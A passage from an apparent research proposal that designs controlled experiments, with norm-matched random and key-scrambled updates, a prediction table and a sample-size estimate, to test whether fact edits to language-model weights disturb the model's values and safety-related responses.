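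4. Apply each group to a fresh copy of the model in a single batch, using one key throughout the formula, and scale the two updates to the same norm.
5. Apply a random change of the same norm to another copy. Then compare all the copies on prompts where the original model was equally confident.

Another control would help separate the effect of the keys from that of the residuals. If Δ is the update and Q is a random orthogonal matrix, ΔQ has the same norm as Δ and produces outputs in the same directions, but it responds to different keys. It also loses the effect of whitening, so it may disturb ordinary text more. ΔC^½QC^(−½) keeps the typical change to ordinary outputs the same, but its norm may differ from that of Δ. Running both would show whether the choice between them matters.

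The table shows how much each change should affect values under three possible explanations:

| Change to the weights | Key overlap | Size of the update | Direction of the residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits with high p | Large, on the predicted prompts | Similar | Large |
| Edits with low p | Small | Similar | Large |
| High-p edits with scrambled keys | Small | Similar | Large |
| Random change | Small | Similar | Small |

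Results like those in the "Key overlap" column would be strong evidence that facts and values share storage, in the sense that their keys overlap. If all four changes did similar harm, the more likely cause would be that facts and values depend on the same later layers. The results could well be mixed, since key overlap and the direction of the residuals may both matter.

The test would need more prompts than most current studies use. It would take about 430 independent prompts per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate of changed responses from a 10% rate. Testing the same prompts on every copy of the model could reduce that number.

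Testing edits on Gemma 2 is another way to limit the effect of weight size. Suresh and Hariharan explain that the model rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so larger weights can't enlarge that output without limit. If edits still damaged values in Gemma 2, the damage would be harder to attribute to weight growth. However, AlphaEdit's efficacy on Gemma 2 2B was only 45%, so the experiment would first need an editor that works on this architecture.

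No published study appears to have run the full experiment. Anand came closest, using unedited and norm-matched random controls, but tested how models judge evidence and didn't measure p. Baser and colleagues measured similarity before editing and compared it with later changes, but only between pairs of facts. *DNAlign* (2026) notes that methods like AlphaEdit focus on updating facts and largely neglect behavioral alignment, which may be why the two approaches haven't yet been combined. A simpler first step would be to repeat Baser and colleagues' comparison with a harmful request or a moral judgment in place of the second fact.
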